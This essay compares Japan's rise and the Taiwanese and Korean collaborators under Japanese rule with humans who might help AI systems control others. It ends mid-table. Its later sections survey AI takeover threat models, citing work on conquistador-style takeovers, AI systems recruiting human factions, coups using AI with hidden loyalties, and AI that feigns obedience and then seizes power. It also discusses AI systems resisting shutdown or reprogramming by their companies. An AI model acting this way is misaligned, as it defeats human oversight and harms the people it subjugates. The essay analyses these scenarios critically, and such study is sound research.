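The fear was reasonable. Britain occupied the Korean islands of Geomundo in 1885. Russia leased Port Arthur in 1898 and occupied Manchuria in 1900. France had landed troops in Taiwan during its war with China in 1884–85, so Japan might not have been the only power interested in the island.

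However, Britain left Geomundo in 1887 after Russia gave assurances that it would not take Korean territory. Rival powers could sometimes keep one another out of a weak country, as Stein had hoped. In January 1901 Russia proposed making Korea neutral under an international guarantee. Japan refused to discuss this while Russian troops were in Manchuria, because they could have entered Korea from there if Russia broke its word. Japan's distrust was understandable, but because it refused to discuss the proposal, nobody knows whether such a guarantee would have held. Japan ignored Korea's declaration of neutrality in 1904.

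The argument is also much weaker for the years after 1905. Russia had lost the war and twice promised not to obstruct Japan in Korea. Even if Japan had to fight to keep Russia out, it did not necessarily have to annex Korea in 1910, when no rival was close to taking the country.

### Siam, Turkey and other comparisons

Siam escaped colonisation partly because it lay between British and French territory, and it gave up land to both powers. It had ended its unequal treaties by the late 1930s without acquiring any new colonies. The Treaty of Lausanne ended foreign courts and other special privileges for foreigners in Turkey in 1923, after Turkey had lost its empire and defeated a Greek invasion.

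Siam and Turkey, like the British treaty of 1894, suggest that a non-Western state could gain legal equality without taking colonies, although both finished revising their treaties after the First World War, when the powers may have been more willing to agree. The two cases do not settle whether such a state could also have become a great power. Neither country became one, but neither had Japan's industry or navy, and Siam had about 8 million people around 1910 to Japan's 50 million. Their lower rank is therefore weak evidence of how Japan would have fared without new colonies.

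Germany is a closer match in rank. It was a great power from its foundation in 1871 and took its first overseas colony only in 1884. But its rise involved conquest, since it had annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France, and as a European state it did not have to persuade anyone that it was civilized. Germany's case shows that a country could be a great power without overseas colonies, but not that the other powers would have accepted an Asian country on the same terms.

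### What a fair counterfactual would need to show

Anyone who claims that Japan could have risen without colonies has to say which part of the history they would change, since some changes are much larger than others. If Japan had only declined to take Taiwan, it would still have had its victory over China, the indemnity and the fleet. Showing that Japan would have ranked lower without Taiwan would require evidence that the island influenced another government or helped to win the war with Russia. The records of the 1902 alliance and the embassies of 1905 contain little evidence of either.

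Japan could also conceivably have beaten Russia and then left Korea independent. The powers were opening embassies in Tokyo before Japan annexed Korea. But a fair account of this alternative would have to explain how Korea could have stayed out of Russian hands, who would have guaranteed its neutrality, and how a Japanese cabinet could have defended such a settlement to the public. In September 1905, crowds rioted in Tokyo because they thought the peace terms were too lenient on Russia.

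The question is hardest to answer if the wars are removed along with the colonies. Without a quarrel over Korea, Japan would probably not have fought China in 1894 or Russia in 1904, and those victories did more for its rank than anything else. Britain might still have wanted an ally against Russia, but Japan would have had less reason to seek the alliance and, without the Chinese indemnity, fewer battleships to offer. To show that a peaceful Japan could have become a great power, one would have to show either that it could have paid for a strong fleet some other way, or that the powers would have given a large, industrialising Asian country the same rank before it had beaten one of them in war.

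## What Taiwanese and Koreans who worked with Japan received

Tens of thousands of Taiwanese and Koreans died as Japan took and held their countries. Others guided Japanese troops, petitioned for Japanese rule, signed Japan's treaties or traded under its protection, and some of them grew rich. But Japan treated its helpers very unequally. The largest group of helpers, a Korean organisation with at least 100,000 members, had publicly urged Japan to annex Korea. Japan dissolved it within weeks of the annexation.

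### Deaths in Taiwan and Korea

Japanese troops landed in northern Taiwan at the end of May 1895, days after officials and local leaders had declared a Republic of Formosa. The Japanese army lost 333 men in combat that year and 6,903 to disease. A common estimate of deaths on the other side is 14,000, including civilians, but this is much rougher than the army's count of its own dead. Charrington (2026), in *Japanese Atrocities in the Invasions and Colonisation of Taiwan, 1874–1945*, writes that both sides committed crimes against civilians, and that Japanese ground forces sometimes "cleared" towns and villages that resisted.

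The killing continued after the republic fell. In the summer of 1896, Japanese troops massacred villagers in Yunlin, in western Taiwan, and newspapers as far away as Nebraska reported it. Later writers often put the dead at about 6,000, but that figure is uncertain too. The National Policy Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, puts the number of "rebels" killed from 1898 to 1902 at 11,950. "Rebel" was the colonial government's label, and its forces also harmed people who weren't fighters. The Taipei Times (2024) describes sweeps around Kaohsiung in late 1898 with hundreds of civilian victims, and counts eleven more revolts between 1907 and 1916.

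In Korea the worst fighting followed the disbanding of the Korean army in August 1907. A University of Central Arkansas chronology records that 68 Korean and four Japanese soldiers died in a clash in Seoul on the day of the disbanding. Many of the dismissed soldiers joined guerrilla bands known as the Righteous Armies. An official Japanese statement, printed in Papers Past's *Korean Insurgents* (1908), put the dead between July 1907 and August 1908 at 12,916 insurgents and 169 Japanese. The Japanese garrison's own history of the campaign, published in 1913, put the Korean total at about 17,800 by 1911. Both figures come from the Japanese army. The 1908 statement's ratio of 76 Korean deaths to one Japanese could mean that the guerrillas were badly armed, that soldiers counted dead villagers as insurgents, or both.

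The figures for 1919 vary far more. On 1 March, Korean activists read out a declaration of independence in Seoul, and demonstrations spread across the country for about two months. Japanese officials counted about 550 deaths and 14,000 arrests, according to Monash University's *3.1 Movement*. Bak Eun-sik, a Korean historian and independence activist, counted 7,509 dead, 15,961 injured and 46,948 jailed. Myung-hwan Kim (2021), whose *The Japanese Military and Regular Police's Placement and Suppression...* studies how Japan put down the demonstrations, repeats Bak's numbers. South Korea's president put the deaths at over 7,600 in a 2020 speech, reported in Asia Business Daily's *President Moon*, but he also gave the same count of protests as Bak, 1,542, so the speech is probably not independent evidence. Another estimate is about 800 deaths. Officials had reason to undercount, and Bak, writing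 in exile, had no way to check most local reports.

Some Taiwanese and Koreans helped with the repression. Charrington writes that the authorities in Taiwan paid indigenous people to kill resisters, and that Japanese men posed for photographs with the victims' heads. In Korea, the military police did most ordinary police work in the 1910s. Myung-hwan Kim finds that all but 88 of the 8,066 military police there in 1918 had such duties, and that more than half of the force were Korean auxiliaries. They received a wage and some power over their neighbours, but served under Japanese officers.

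### Fighters who surrendered on terms

Some Taiwanese rebels also made agreements with Japan. From 1898, Goto Shimpei, the colony's chief civilian official, offered guerrillas pardons, and sometimes land or work, if they stopped fighting. At least 3,000 accepted, according to the National Policy Foundation.

Lin Shao-mao, a guerrilla leader in southern Taiwan, got unusually good terms from Japan in 1899. He could live with his followers at Houbilin and farm there without paying tax, and officials would stay out. For three years he had something close to a small self-governing territory. Japanese troops killed him there at the end of May 1902.

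Other fighters were killed when they surrendered. On 25 May 1902, more than 250 guerrillas from Yunlin came to six surrender ceremonies, where Japanese forces machine-gunned them. One man, Chien Shui-shou, survived because he had left early, but the Japanese caught and executed him a few months later (Taipei Times, 2022). The National Policy Foundation also reports that over 700 men surrendered in front of Goto at Yilan in June 1898, and that most of them were massacred as soon as Goto left.

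These men could demand terms because they were armed and the new government was weak. In 1898 the colony was costing Tokyo so much that some officials suggested selling it to a Western power. By 1902 the government was stronger and no longer needed their cooperation, but it still had reason to fear them.

### Koo Hsien-jung

Koo Hsien-jung, a merchant from the port of Lukang, had no armed followers. In early June 1895 the republic's president fled Taipei, and unpaid soldiers began looting the city. Merchants there wanted order restored quickly, and Koo went to the Japanese lines near Keelung, told the army that Taipei was undefended and helped guide it there. The army entered the city on 7 June. Three Westerners had gone out for the same purpose, so even without Koo the Japanese would probably have learned that the way was open.

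The colonial government nevertheless rewarded Koo with privileges in businesses it controlled, including salt, camphor, tobacco and opium, and he became one of the richest men on the island. He joined the governor-general's advisory council in 1921. In 1934 he became the first Taiwanese member of the House of Peers, the upper house of Japan's parliament, and he kept the seat until he died in 1937. His family remained prominent under the Chinese Nationalists, who took over the island in 1945.

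Koo's rise did not give other Taiwanese a voice in government. From 1921, Taiwanese campaigners repeatedly petitioned Tokyo for an elected parliament in Taiwan, and Koo helped organise the opposition to them. The campaigners gave up under official pressure in 1934, the same year Koo entered the House of Peers. The emperor appointed him to that seat, and no Taiwanese voter could choose or remove him.

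### The Iljinhoe

The Iljinhoe, or "Advance in Unity Society", was by far the largest group of Koreans to support Japan. Song Byeong-jun, who had worked as an interpreter for the Japanese army, founded it in 1904. It soon merged with a group under Yi Yong-gu, a leader of Tonghak, the religious movement behind a large peasant uprising in 1894. Earlier historians had seldom taken the Iljinhoe's programme of reform seriously, but Moon (2013) does so in *Populist Collaborators*.

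The society wanted a limited monarchy, a national assembly and protection for lives and property. It also resisted taxes. In some districts, according to Chandra's review of *Populist Collaborators* (2014), it acted like a state within the state, collecting taxes by its own rules and spending some of the money on schools. It appealed mainly to people the aristocracy had shut out of power. The society claimed a million members, but Chandra gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000.

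During the war with Russia, members of the Iljinhoe carried military supplies for Japan and worked on a railway to the north. The group declared its support for a protectorate days before Japan imposed one in 1905, and in 1907 it took a leading part in forcing Emperor Gojong to abdicate. Its campaign against taxes owed to the royal household also weakened the emperor's finances while the Japanese administration was trying to do the same.

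In December 1909 the leaders petitioned for a union of Korea and Japan. The Japanese cabinet had already decided on annexation, but the petition let Japan say that Koreans had asked for it. The leaders seem to have wanted something other than annexation, since Yi Yong-gu admired the Japanese writer Tarui Tokichi, who had proposed that the two countries merge on equal terms. The treaty of 1910 instead made Korea a Japanese possession.

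Japan ordered the society to disband that September and gave it 150,000 yen. Even if the society had only 100,000 members, this was one and a half yen each. Chandra explains that an organisation for reforming Korea from below could have challenged the centralised government Japan was planning. According to Stanford University's summary of Moon's book, the society had also made enemies of both Japanese officials and Korean elites by trying to take over local tax administration.

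Among the leaders, Song became a viscount and later a count, while Yi Yong-gu declined a title and died in Japan in 1912. Yi is said to have wondered near the end whether the Japanese had deceived him from the beginning. The ordinary members lost their organisation, and the Righteous Armies had already attacked them as traitors for their support.

Tonghak's followers were divided over Japan. Son Byong-hi, its senior leader, had broken with Yi Yong-gu over the Iljinhoe's support for Japan, and in 1919 he was the first to sign the declaration of independence. The independence demonstrators suffered terribly, but afterwards the colonial government made some concessions because it feared further unrest. It stopped using the military police for ordinary policing, although it enlarged the civil police, and it allowed Koreans to publish their own newspapers again. The Iljinhoe's five years of loyal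 service had not won similar concessions.

### Nobles and ministers

The annexation treaty promised titles and money to Koreans whom the Japanese emperor considered deserving. In October 1910 he created 76 Korean peers: 6 marquises, 3 counts, 22 viscounts and 45 barons. Most were relatives of the royal house or former high officials. Eight refused or returned their titles, and one of the eight, Kim Seok-jin, killed himself.

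The money came as government bonds that paid interest. Most barons received 25,000 yen. Yi Wan-yong, the prime minister who had signed the treaty, became a count and received 150,000 yen, as much as the whole Iljinhoe got for disbanding. The former imperial family received an allowance of 1.5 million yen a year.

Japan largely kept these promises. Most of the families held their titles until Japan abolished its peerage in 1947. But the titles carried little power, because Korean peers, unlike Japanese ones, had no right to seats in the House of Peers. The first Korean member, Pak Yeong-hyo, entered by special appointment in 1932.

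The titles also depended on obedience. During the demonstrations of 1919, two viscounts, Kim Yun-sik and Yi Yong-jik, petitioned the Japanese government for independence, and it took their titles away. Yi Wan-yong published warnings telling Koreans to stop demonstrating and became a marquis the following year.

The Korean nobles were useful to Japan in 1910 because their acceptance of titles made annexation look like an agreement between two royal houses rather than a seizure. This helped Japan most in the first months. Japan kept paying the nobles afterwards, perhaps because the payments cost little and a few dozen families without armed or popular support were no threat.

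### Taiwanese subjects in South China

Some Taiwanese gained more from Japanese rule by leaving Taiwan. In *Imperial Gateway*, Shirane (2022) follows those who lived and traded in Fujian. After defeating China, Japan obtained extraterritoriality there for its subjects, who now included the Taiwanese. A Taiwanese merchant in Xiamen answered to the Japanese consul and was exempt from certain Chinese taxes.

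Local Chinese wanted the same protection. Japan had few settlers and little money in the region, so the government in Taiwan registered tens of thousands of Chinese residents as "overseas Taiwanese", including people who had never lived on the island. Britain and the United States were making it harder for ethnic Chinese to claim such protection. Shirane calls the Japanese practice "proxy colonialism", because these people gave Japan a presence in a province it did not govern.

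The arrangement also gave its beneficiaries some freedom from Japan. Two of Taiwan's leading families, the Lins of Banqiao and the Lins of Wufeng, had members in Xiamen who were both Chinese and Japanese nationals. Some worked for companies based in Taiwan while holding Chinese government posts. Taiwanese opium dealers shared their profits with local Chinese authorities, but not with Japanese officials until Japan occupied the coast in 1938. Other Taiwanese used the mainland as a base for movements against Japanese rule.

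Much of the harm fell on Chinese who lived nearby. Chinese officials lost tax revenue and could not easily prosecute criminals who had Japanese papers. Japan could also claim that it was protecting overseas Taiwanese when it sent police or soldiers, as it did in Xiamen in 1900.

In Taiwan, the same people were second-class subjects. They lacked equal access to schools and welfare. According to 1914-1918-online, Goto and his superior, the governor-general Kodama Gentaro, were among the officials who favoured separate schools for Taiwanese children. Japan did not trust Taiwanese to bear arms as soldiers until 1942. Shirane describes a hierarchy with the Japanese at the top, Taiwanese and Koreans below them, and Chinese lower still. Taiwan's upland indigenous people, whom officials called savages, had fewer privileges than the island's ethnic Chinese majority.

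During the war that began in 1937, tens of thousands of Taiwanese went to occupied China and Southeast Asia as interpreters, labourers, nurses and officials. Some were under pressure to go, while others wanted the higher pay or believed in the cause. They often supervised local civilians and Allied prisoners while taking orders from the Japanese. After Japan lost, Allied courts treated them as part of the Japanese forces. The courts convicted 173 Taiwanese and 148 Koreans of war crimes, and 26 of the Taiwanese and 23 of the Koreans were executed.

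### The dispute over "collaborator"

In Korea the word "collaborator" is close to "traitor". In the 2000s, South Korean governments set up commissions that named about 1,000 collaborators and took back land from some of their descendants. Historians disagree partly about whether "collaborator" describes what people like the Iljinhoe's members were trying to do.

Moon calls the Iljinhoe "populist" and says its members were willing to sacrifice the monarchy's sovereignty if that secured rights and equality for the people. They worked with Japan toward a goal that Japan did not share, and Japan dissolved the society. In *Yumi Moon*, a Stanford University profile, she explains that the dissolution led her to ask what being a collaborator had meant.

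The Korean historian Young Hee Suh accepts that the society roused many people against the court and its officials. But in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe 一進会 Studies* (2016), Suh doubts that its leaders wanted reform for its own sake. Some members took up tenants' complaints against estate supervisors and then took the supervisors' jobs. According to Suh, almost the society's only work of enlightenment was one school, paid for with withheld taxes, and Gojong's government had used the same kind of revenue for its own modernisation. Suh argues that Song and Yi Yong-gu were ambitious men of low rank who needed Japan's help to get past aristocrats such as Yi Wan-yong.

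Suh's best evidence is that so many provincial members left after the petition for union that the leaders had to declare their support for the Korean court. The leaders evidently did not speak for the members on independence. But the departures also support part of Moon's case, since people who left over the petition had presumably joined for some other reason, such as lower taxes. The word "collaborator" fits Song much better than it fits a farmer who joined in 1904 to resist a tax collector.

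In an early article on the society, Chandra says its dealings with Japan struck him as more foolish than wicked. He thinks that by 1909 its leaders had made so many enemies at home that they had almost no choice but to rely on Japan.

The helpers outside the Iljinhoe gave other reasons. Koo reportedly said it was better to be a dog in peaceful times than a human being in times of disorder. Yi Wan-yong presented annexation as the only course left open by Korea's weakness and the international situation. These explanations suited both men, who had profited, but they may still have been sincere. Taipei was being looted in June 1895, and by 1910 every power that might have helped Korea had refused. Necessity is a weaker justification for what they did later, because nothing obliged Koo to campaign against a Taiwanese parliament.

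### Who kept their rewards

| Who | What they received | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrillas who surrendered in Taiwan | Pardons, and for some land or work | For many, a few years at most |
| Koo Hsien-jung | Business privileges, later a seat in the House of Peers | From 1895 until his death in 1937 |
| The Iljinhoe's members | Influence during the protectorate, then 150,000 yen to share | Until September 1910 |
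| Korean peers | Titles and bonds | Mostly until 1947, if they stayed loyal |
| Taiwanese in South China | Japanese legal protection and freedom from some Chinese taxes | Until Japan's defeat in 1945 |

People with followers of their own did worst. While Japanese control was incomplete, Japan had reason to bargain with Lin Shao-mao, who had fighters, and the Iljinhoe, which had a mass membership. Once control was secure, those followers became a reason to get rid of both. Koo and the peers, who had no following that could threaten the government, kept their rewards for decades. Five cases are too few to establish a rule. They also probably make helping Japan look more beneficial than it was, because minor helpers who got nothing left few records.

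Taiwanese in South China had better leverage because many could fall back on Chinese nationality or deal with Chinese officials if Japan disappointed them. This leverage depended on China remaining outside Japanese control, and it didn't help people in Taiwan, where no rival government could take them in.

None of these people was in Japan's position. Japan could have refused Britain's terms in 1901, and would have kept its own army, courts and taxes if Britain had later broken its word. The Iljinhoe had no troops or treaty, and could appeal against its dissolution only to the government that had ordered it. Even statehood and treaties had not protected Korea in 1905.

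## The argument that some humans could gain standing by helping AI systems rule others

Many of the Koreans and Taiwanese who worked with Japan hoped for protection or advancement under a power they could not defeat. Other people might one day face a similar choice, if AI systems come to hold most of the world's power and want help in controlling everyone else. The argument that helping would bring standing, meaning claims that the AI systems would not override at will, has five premises:

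1. Several AI systems hold most of the power, and none can rule alone.
2. These systems keep rules among themselves, such as not taking one another's property.
3. The rules do not have to cover humans.
4. Some humans are useful to the AI systems in controlling the rest.
5. The AI systems reward those humans with standing.

No single writer defends the whole argument. Its premises come from separate debates about property, law and conquest, and some writers who support one premise give reasons to doubt another.

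Writers who compare advanced AI with colonial rule usually use the Spanish conquistadors as their example. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, published by E-International Relations, quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and others that likens the arrival of AI to the arrival of the conquistadors. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with Japan's rule in Taiwan and Korea, so that comparison has not yet been criticized as the conquistador one has.

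### Whether several AI systems would share power

A balance of power among AI systems requires several of comparable strength, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone can count on this. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways to end up with only one AI. An early breakthrough could let one AI overtake its competitors and control the world. Several AIs could also build a single successor to represent all their goals, or merge to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict which outcome is more likely. But they count any number of copies working toward the same end as one AI, so a world full of AI systems might still have no balance of power.

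In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi thinks a sudden winner is unlikely. He uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of AI systems doing the research that improves AI software. In this model, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI systems do research faster in proportion to their efficiency. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes them four times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but they do it four times as fast, so it takes half the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the research makes them only about 1.4 times as efficient. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows.

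Guive puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI at perhaps 50 per cent, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. But developers were also adding computing power and data in those years, and a sudden burst of software progress would leave no time to build many more chips, so he gives such a burst only a 5 to 10 per cent chance. The point about chips is reasonable, but the figure is one person's judgment. He also argues, using examples from late-2025 models, that AI abilities are too uneven for a sudden leap past humans. Even a slow rise would not guarantee lasting rivals, because AI systems could still merge or agree on one successor.

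### Rules that might protect humans too

If several AI systems did share power, they would probably want some rules. Guive describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. Forty-nine American states could amend the constitution to take Alaskans' property, worth roughly $1 trillion, and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody else in America would then feel safe, and people would stop working and investing.

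He applies the same reasoning to humans whose labour is obsolete and who live on what they own. An AI that joined in seizing their property would have reason to worry that its own might be seized next. If he is right, AI systems could have reason to leave humans' property alone even if they neither cared about humans nor needed their work, and humans would not have to earn that protection by helping to rule others.

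The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this argument. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compares a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the residents will respect their property. Hanson thinks what robots want matters less than whether humans and robots accept the same law for settling disputes. His hope depends on the robots using the same law with humans as with one another, but under the third premise they need not do so.

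*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that, at first glance, an AI gains by taking someone's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to an AI, stealing it would cost 10, and the farmer could produce goods worth 30. The AI would gain 90 from theft and at most 30 from leaving the farmer alone, so law would have to raise the cost of theft above 70 to protect the farm. The reply describes a shift from expecting law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are to finding Hanson's view somewhat more plausible.

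### Rules that leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems could respect one another's property and still take ours. In If Anyone Builds It, they point out that nobody thinks a man is a thief for taking eggs from the hen in his barn. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say when that arrangement would end, but one could safely predict that the humans would eventually hold the power.

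Unlike hens and mice, which have never been able to make contracts or sue, humans already own most things in the economy that AI systems are entering, and can talk to those systems. Guive cites Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them. He adds that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe from it. But Amazon does not run the courts that protect the man. A better comparison would be a group that made the law and left others without legal protection.

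American slavery is such a case. Until 1865 white Americans in the slave states had firm property law among themselves, and it treated enslaved people as property. Slaveholders could see whom the law protected and whom it treated as property, so the enslavement of Africans did not lead them to conclude that their own land was unsafe. Shogo Suzuki describes how European states in the nineteenth century also kept one set of rules among themselves and a different set for outsiders. AI systems would be able to tell themselves apart from humans at least as easily.

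Obvious differences such as race do not always determine who fights whom, though. White Germans fought white Englishmen, and each side sought allies among peoples who resembled it much less. Guive likewise sees no reason to expect all AI systems to side against all humans, unless humans give them a common grievance by denying them rights. This is one of his reasons for wanting AI systems to have property rights now.

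He admits that the stronger side has sometimes gained by taking everything. His clearest example is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European colonists found no local authorities to negotiate with, killed many of the inhabitants and removed the rest. He thinks AI systems are more likely to do this to humans if humans suddenly encounter a powerful, separate society of AIs. If varied AI systems develop gradually inside human companies and institutions, he expects them to adopt existing property rules.

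The disagreement partly depends on how AI systems would judge one another. If they have to go by past conduct, an AI that robs humans gives the others some reason to distrust it. But *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them. Humans would not be skilled enough to take part. An AI that could check another's intentions directly would have little reason to care how the other had treated humans.

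Guive doubts that AI systems could verify one another's intentions so easily. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. The harder this verification turns out to be, the stronger his case that AI systems would leave human property alone.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the law before AI systems become that powerful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that current law puts humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by trying to disempower it, although both would be better off at peace.

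The conflict arises because AI companies own their systems. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to switch the first one off or reprogram it. The system then has good reason to resist, since otherwise it could not pursue its goals. Threatening it with legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

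The proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a serious breach. But courts could enforce many smaller bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each side would gain a little from every trade, and the gains expected from many future trades would make peace worth more to both sides than winning a conflict.

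Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would not have this effect, because it would benefit AI systems mainly at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems became more capable.

The proposal requires humans to have something that AI systems want. It relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and has bookkeeping that would take it an hour. If a person will do the bookkeeping for $100, the AI gains $900 by hiring them, even if they take a day.

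The principle does not guarantee that the wage will buy enough food, or that AI systems will hire people rather than take their land. Guive's argument does not rely on human labour, because he thinks property rights would hold without it. He also expects AI rights to encourage companies to build better systems. If an AI owned its wages, the company that trained it would recover the cost only if the AI wanted to repay it, so companies would have more reason to build AIs that did.

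If either plan works, humans could have standing through law or trade without having to help AI systems rule others. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen. Protecting people who have something to trade is also not the same as protecting everyone, because one service people might sell is help in controlling others.

### Human helpers

The best-known case for expecting AI systems to use human helpers is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which argues that small forces with modest advantages can conquer very large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of his army.

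Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. The city of Tlaxcala sheltered Cortés after he fled the capital with heavy losses, and then joined him in a general uprising. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro landed with only 168 soldiers but used a captured emperor to give orders to the Incas. He later ruled through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca, whose rebellion against him failed.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war among humans in which one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to suppress those who do not. Many of the humans who helped might not realise they had been working for AI rule until it was too late to stop.

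Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, makes a similar argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Patel. He imagines an AI that threatens some leaders and tempts others with technology. He thinks it plausible that human factions, each trying to look after itself, would do "much of the work of subjugating humanity".

Matthew Barnett and other readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that it understated the role of disease. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in both empires. In Peru it killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. He also points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with the help of local allies and without a plague. But Afonso's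 success is a weaker precedent, because taking ports is a smaller task than ruling an empire.

The smallpox objection weakens the claim that a small force can overcome a large society more than the claim that conquerors find local helpers. Almost everyone in the army that took Tenochtitlán was local, however many people smallpox killed. But disease may explain why those helpers were enough to win, and an AI might need many more of them against a healthy, united society.

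There is more reason to doubt that AI systems would need human helpers for long. Cortés had few Spaniards and couldn't quickly get more, but an AI system can copy itself if it has the computers. As Shulman told Patel, an AI that makes its allies stronger also needs fewer of them. He recalled that in the initial invasions of the Iraq wars, American forces with better-aimed weapons inflicted something like 100 times the losses they suffered.

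Cheap robots would further reduce the need for human help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Today's robots cannot do most of what a guard or a police officer does. If robots become able to, few humans could afford to work for so little. Human help would therefore be worth most while humans still controlled the armies, power stations and data centres, and much less after AI systems had taken them over.

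### Whether helpers would get standing

The fifth premise has the least support. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region, breaking the treaties they had signed. Shulman likewise says in the interview with Patel that the Spaniards gradually subjugated all of their allies. Tlaxcala did better than these summaries suggest. It kept its own local government and some privileges under the Spanish crown, but its people still became Spanish subjects.

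Helpers would have to act before they knew whether the AI systems would keep their promises. An AI might keep its word because it still needed to recruit others, who would be watching how it treated its earlier helpers. That reason would disappear once it had nobody left to recruit. It might also keep paying helpers because the payments were cheap, much as Japan kept paying Korea's nobles. A helper could live comfortably on these payments for decades without having standing, since the AI could stop paying at any time.

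Rivalry among AI systems could give helpers more security. If one AI broke a promise, a helper with useful skills or followers might be able to switch to another. But this would work only while the AI systems competed for human help. If they had agreed that their rules did not cover humans, they could also agree not to take in one another's former helpers.

This is a serious problem for the whole argument. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI systems could leave humans out of their rules because humans are too weak to enforce a claim and AIs would not distrust one another for robbing humans. Both reasons apply equally to the humans who helped. If AI systems would instead distrust one that betrayed its helpers, they might also distrust one that robbed everybody else, and then people would not need to help to be safe.

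The argument therefore depends on AI systems treating a promise to a helper as binding while treating other humans' property as free to take. This is possible, since governments have reliably paid informers while persecuting the people those informers reported. But governments usually continue to need informers, while AI systems with enough cameras and robots might not. The argument would be more plausible if someone could name a kind of help that AI systems would need from humans indefinitely.

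Humans could also offer legal rights and money to AI systems that expose other systems' plans to take over. Governments have an advantage in such bargaining because they can write their promises into law and have courts enforce them. AI systems plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying, which might make them distrust one another. Governments might still be too slow or offer too little, and they could not easily check which AI was telling the truth. But if such a deal worked, it would protect humans in general, not just those who had helped an AI.

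Even if the argument is wrong about rewards, people might still act on it. An AI system could recruit helpers with promises it did not intend to keep, and those who believed it could do as much harm as if the promises were true. Some might help without believing the promises, because they expected others to help and did not want to be on the losing side.

### Takeovers without this bargain

A small group of humans could also use obedient AI systems to seize power. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try. These humans would rule with the AI systems as their tools, and would not depend on the systems to grant them standing as long as the systems kept obeying them.

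Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could change this:

- A leader could replace these people with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that later run weapons or government offices.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

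The human accomplices of such a leader would be in much the same position as an AI's helpers. They might be useful during the coup, but afterwards the leader could replace even his "closest allies" with AI systems. One can only guess how likely this is. Members of the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over.

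Forethought warns that a coup could also lead to AI rule, if the AI systems that carried it out had only been pretending to obey and later seized power from the plotters. The plotters would then have unknowingly helped AI systems rule others, without being promised anything in return.

Humans might also lose their influence without a coup or conquest, in what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's votes, purchases and labor. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it raised most of its money from AI companies instead, that reason would be weaker, and citizens could no longer put much pressure on it by going on strike.

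No AI system would have to plan this, and there might be no rebellion for human helpers to suppress. Some people could grow rich by replacing others with AI, but their wealth would depend on laws and institutions that relied less each year on humans, including those who had grown rich this way.

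## Where the comparison between Japan and human helpers holds and fails

Japan and the Iljinhoe, the Korean society that petitioned for union with Japan, each made itself useful to a stronger power. Japan gained an alliance with Britain and remained Britain's legal equal after the alliance ended. The Iljinhoe gained some influence but lost it when Japan ordered it to disband. Humans who helped AI systems control other humans could end up like Japan, like the Iljinhoe or like neither.

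The table compares the three on five relevant points. Its last column covers the case where AI systems already hold most of the world's power.

| | Japan among the powers | The Iljinhoe under Japan | Human helpers among AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent force | Its own army, navy and taxes | Many members but no troops | Little, if AI systems run the armies and power stations |
| Lasting usefulness | About 20 years as Britain's ally | About 6 years | Unknown, perhaps short |
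| Ability to close the gap in strength | High, since it could buy and copy modern weapons | None | Low, unless humans control AI systems of their own |
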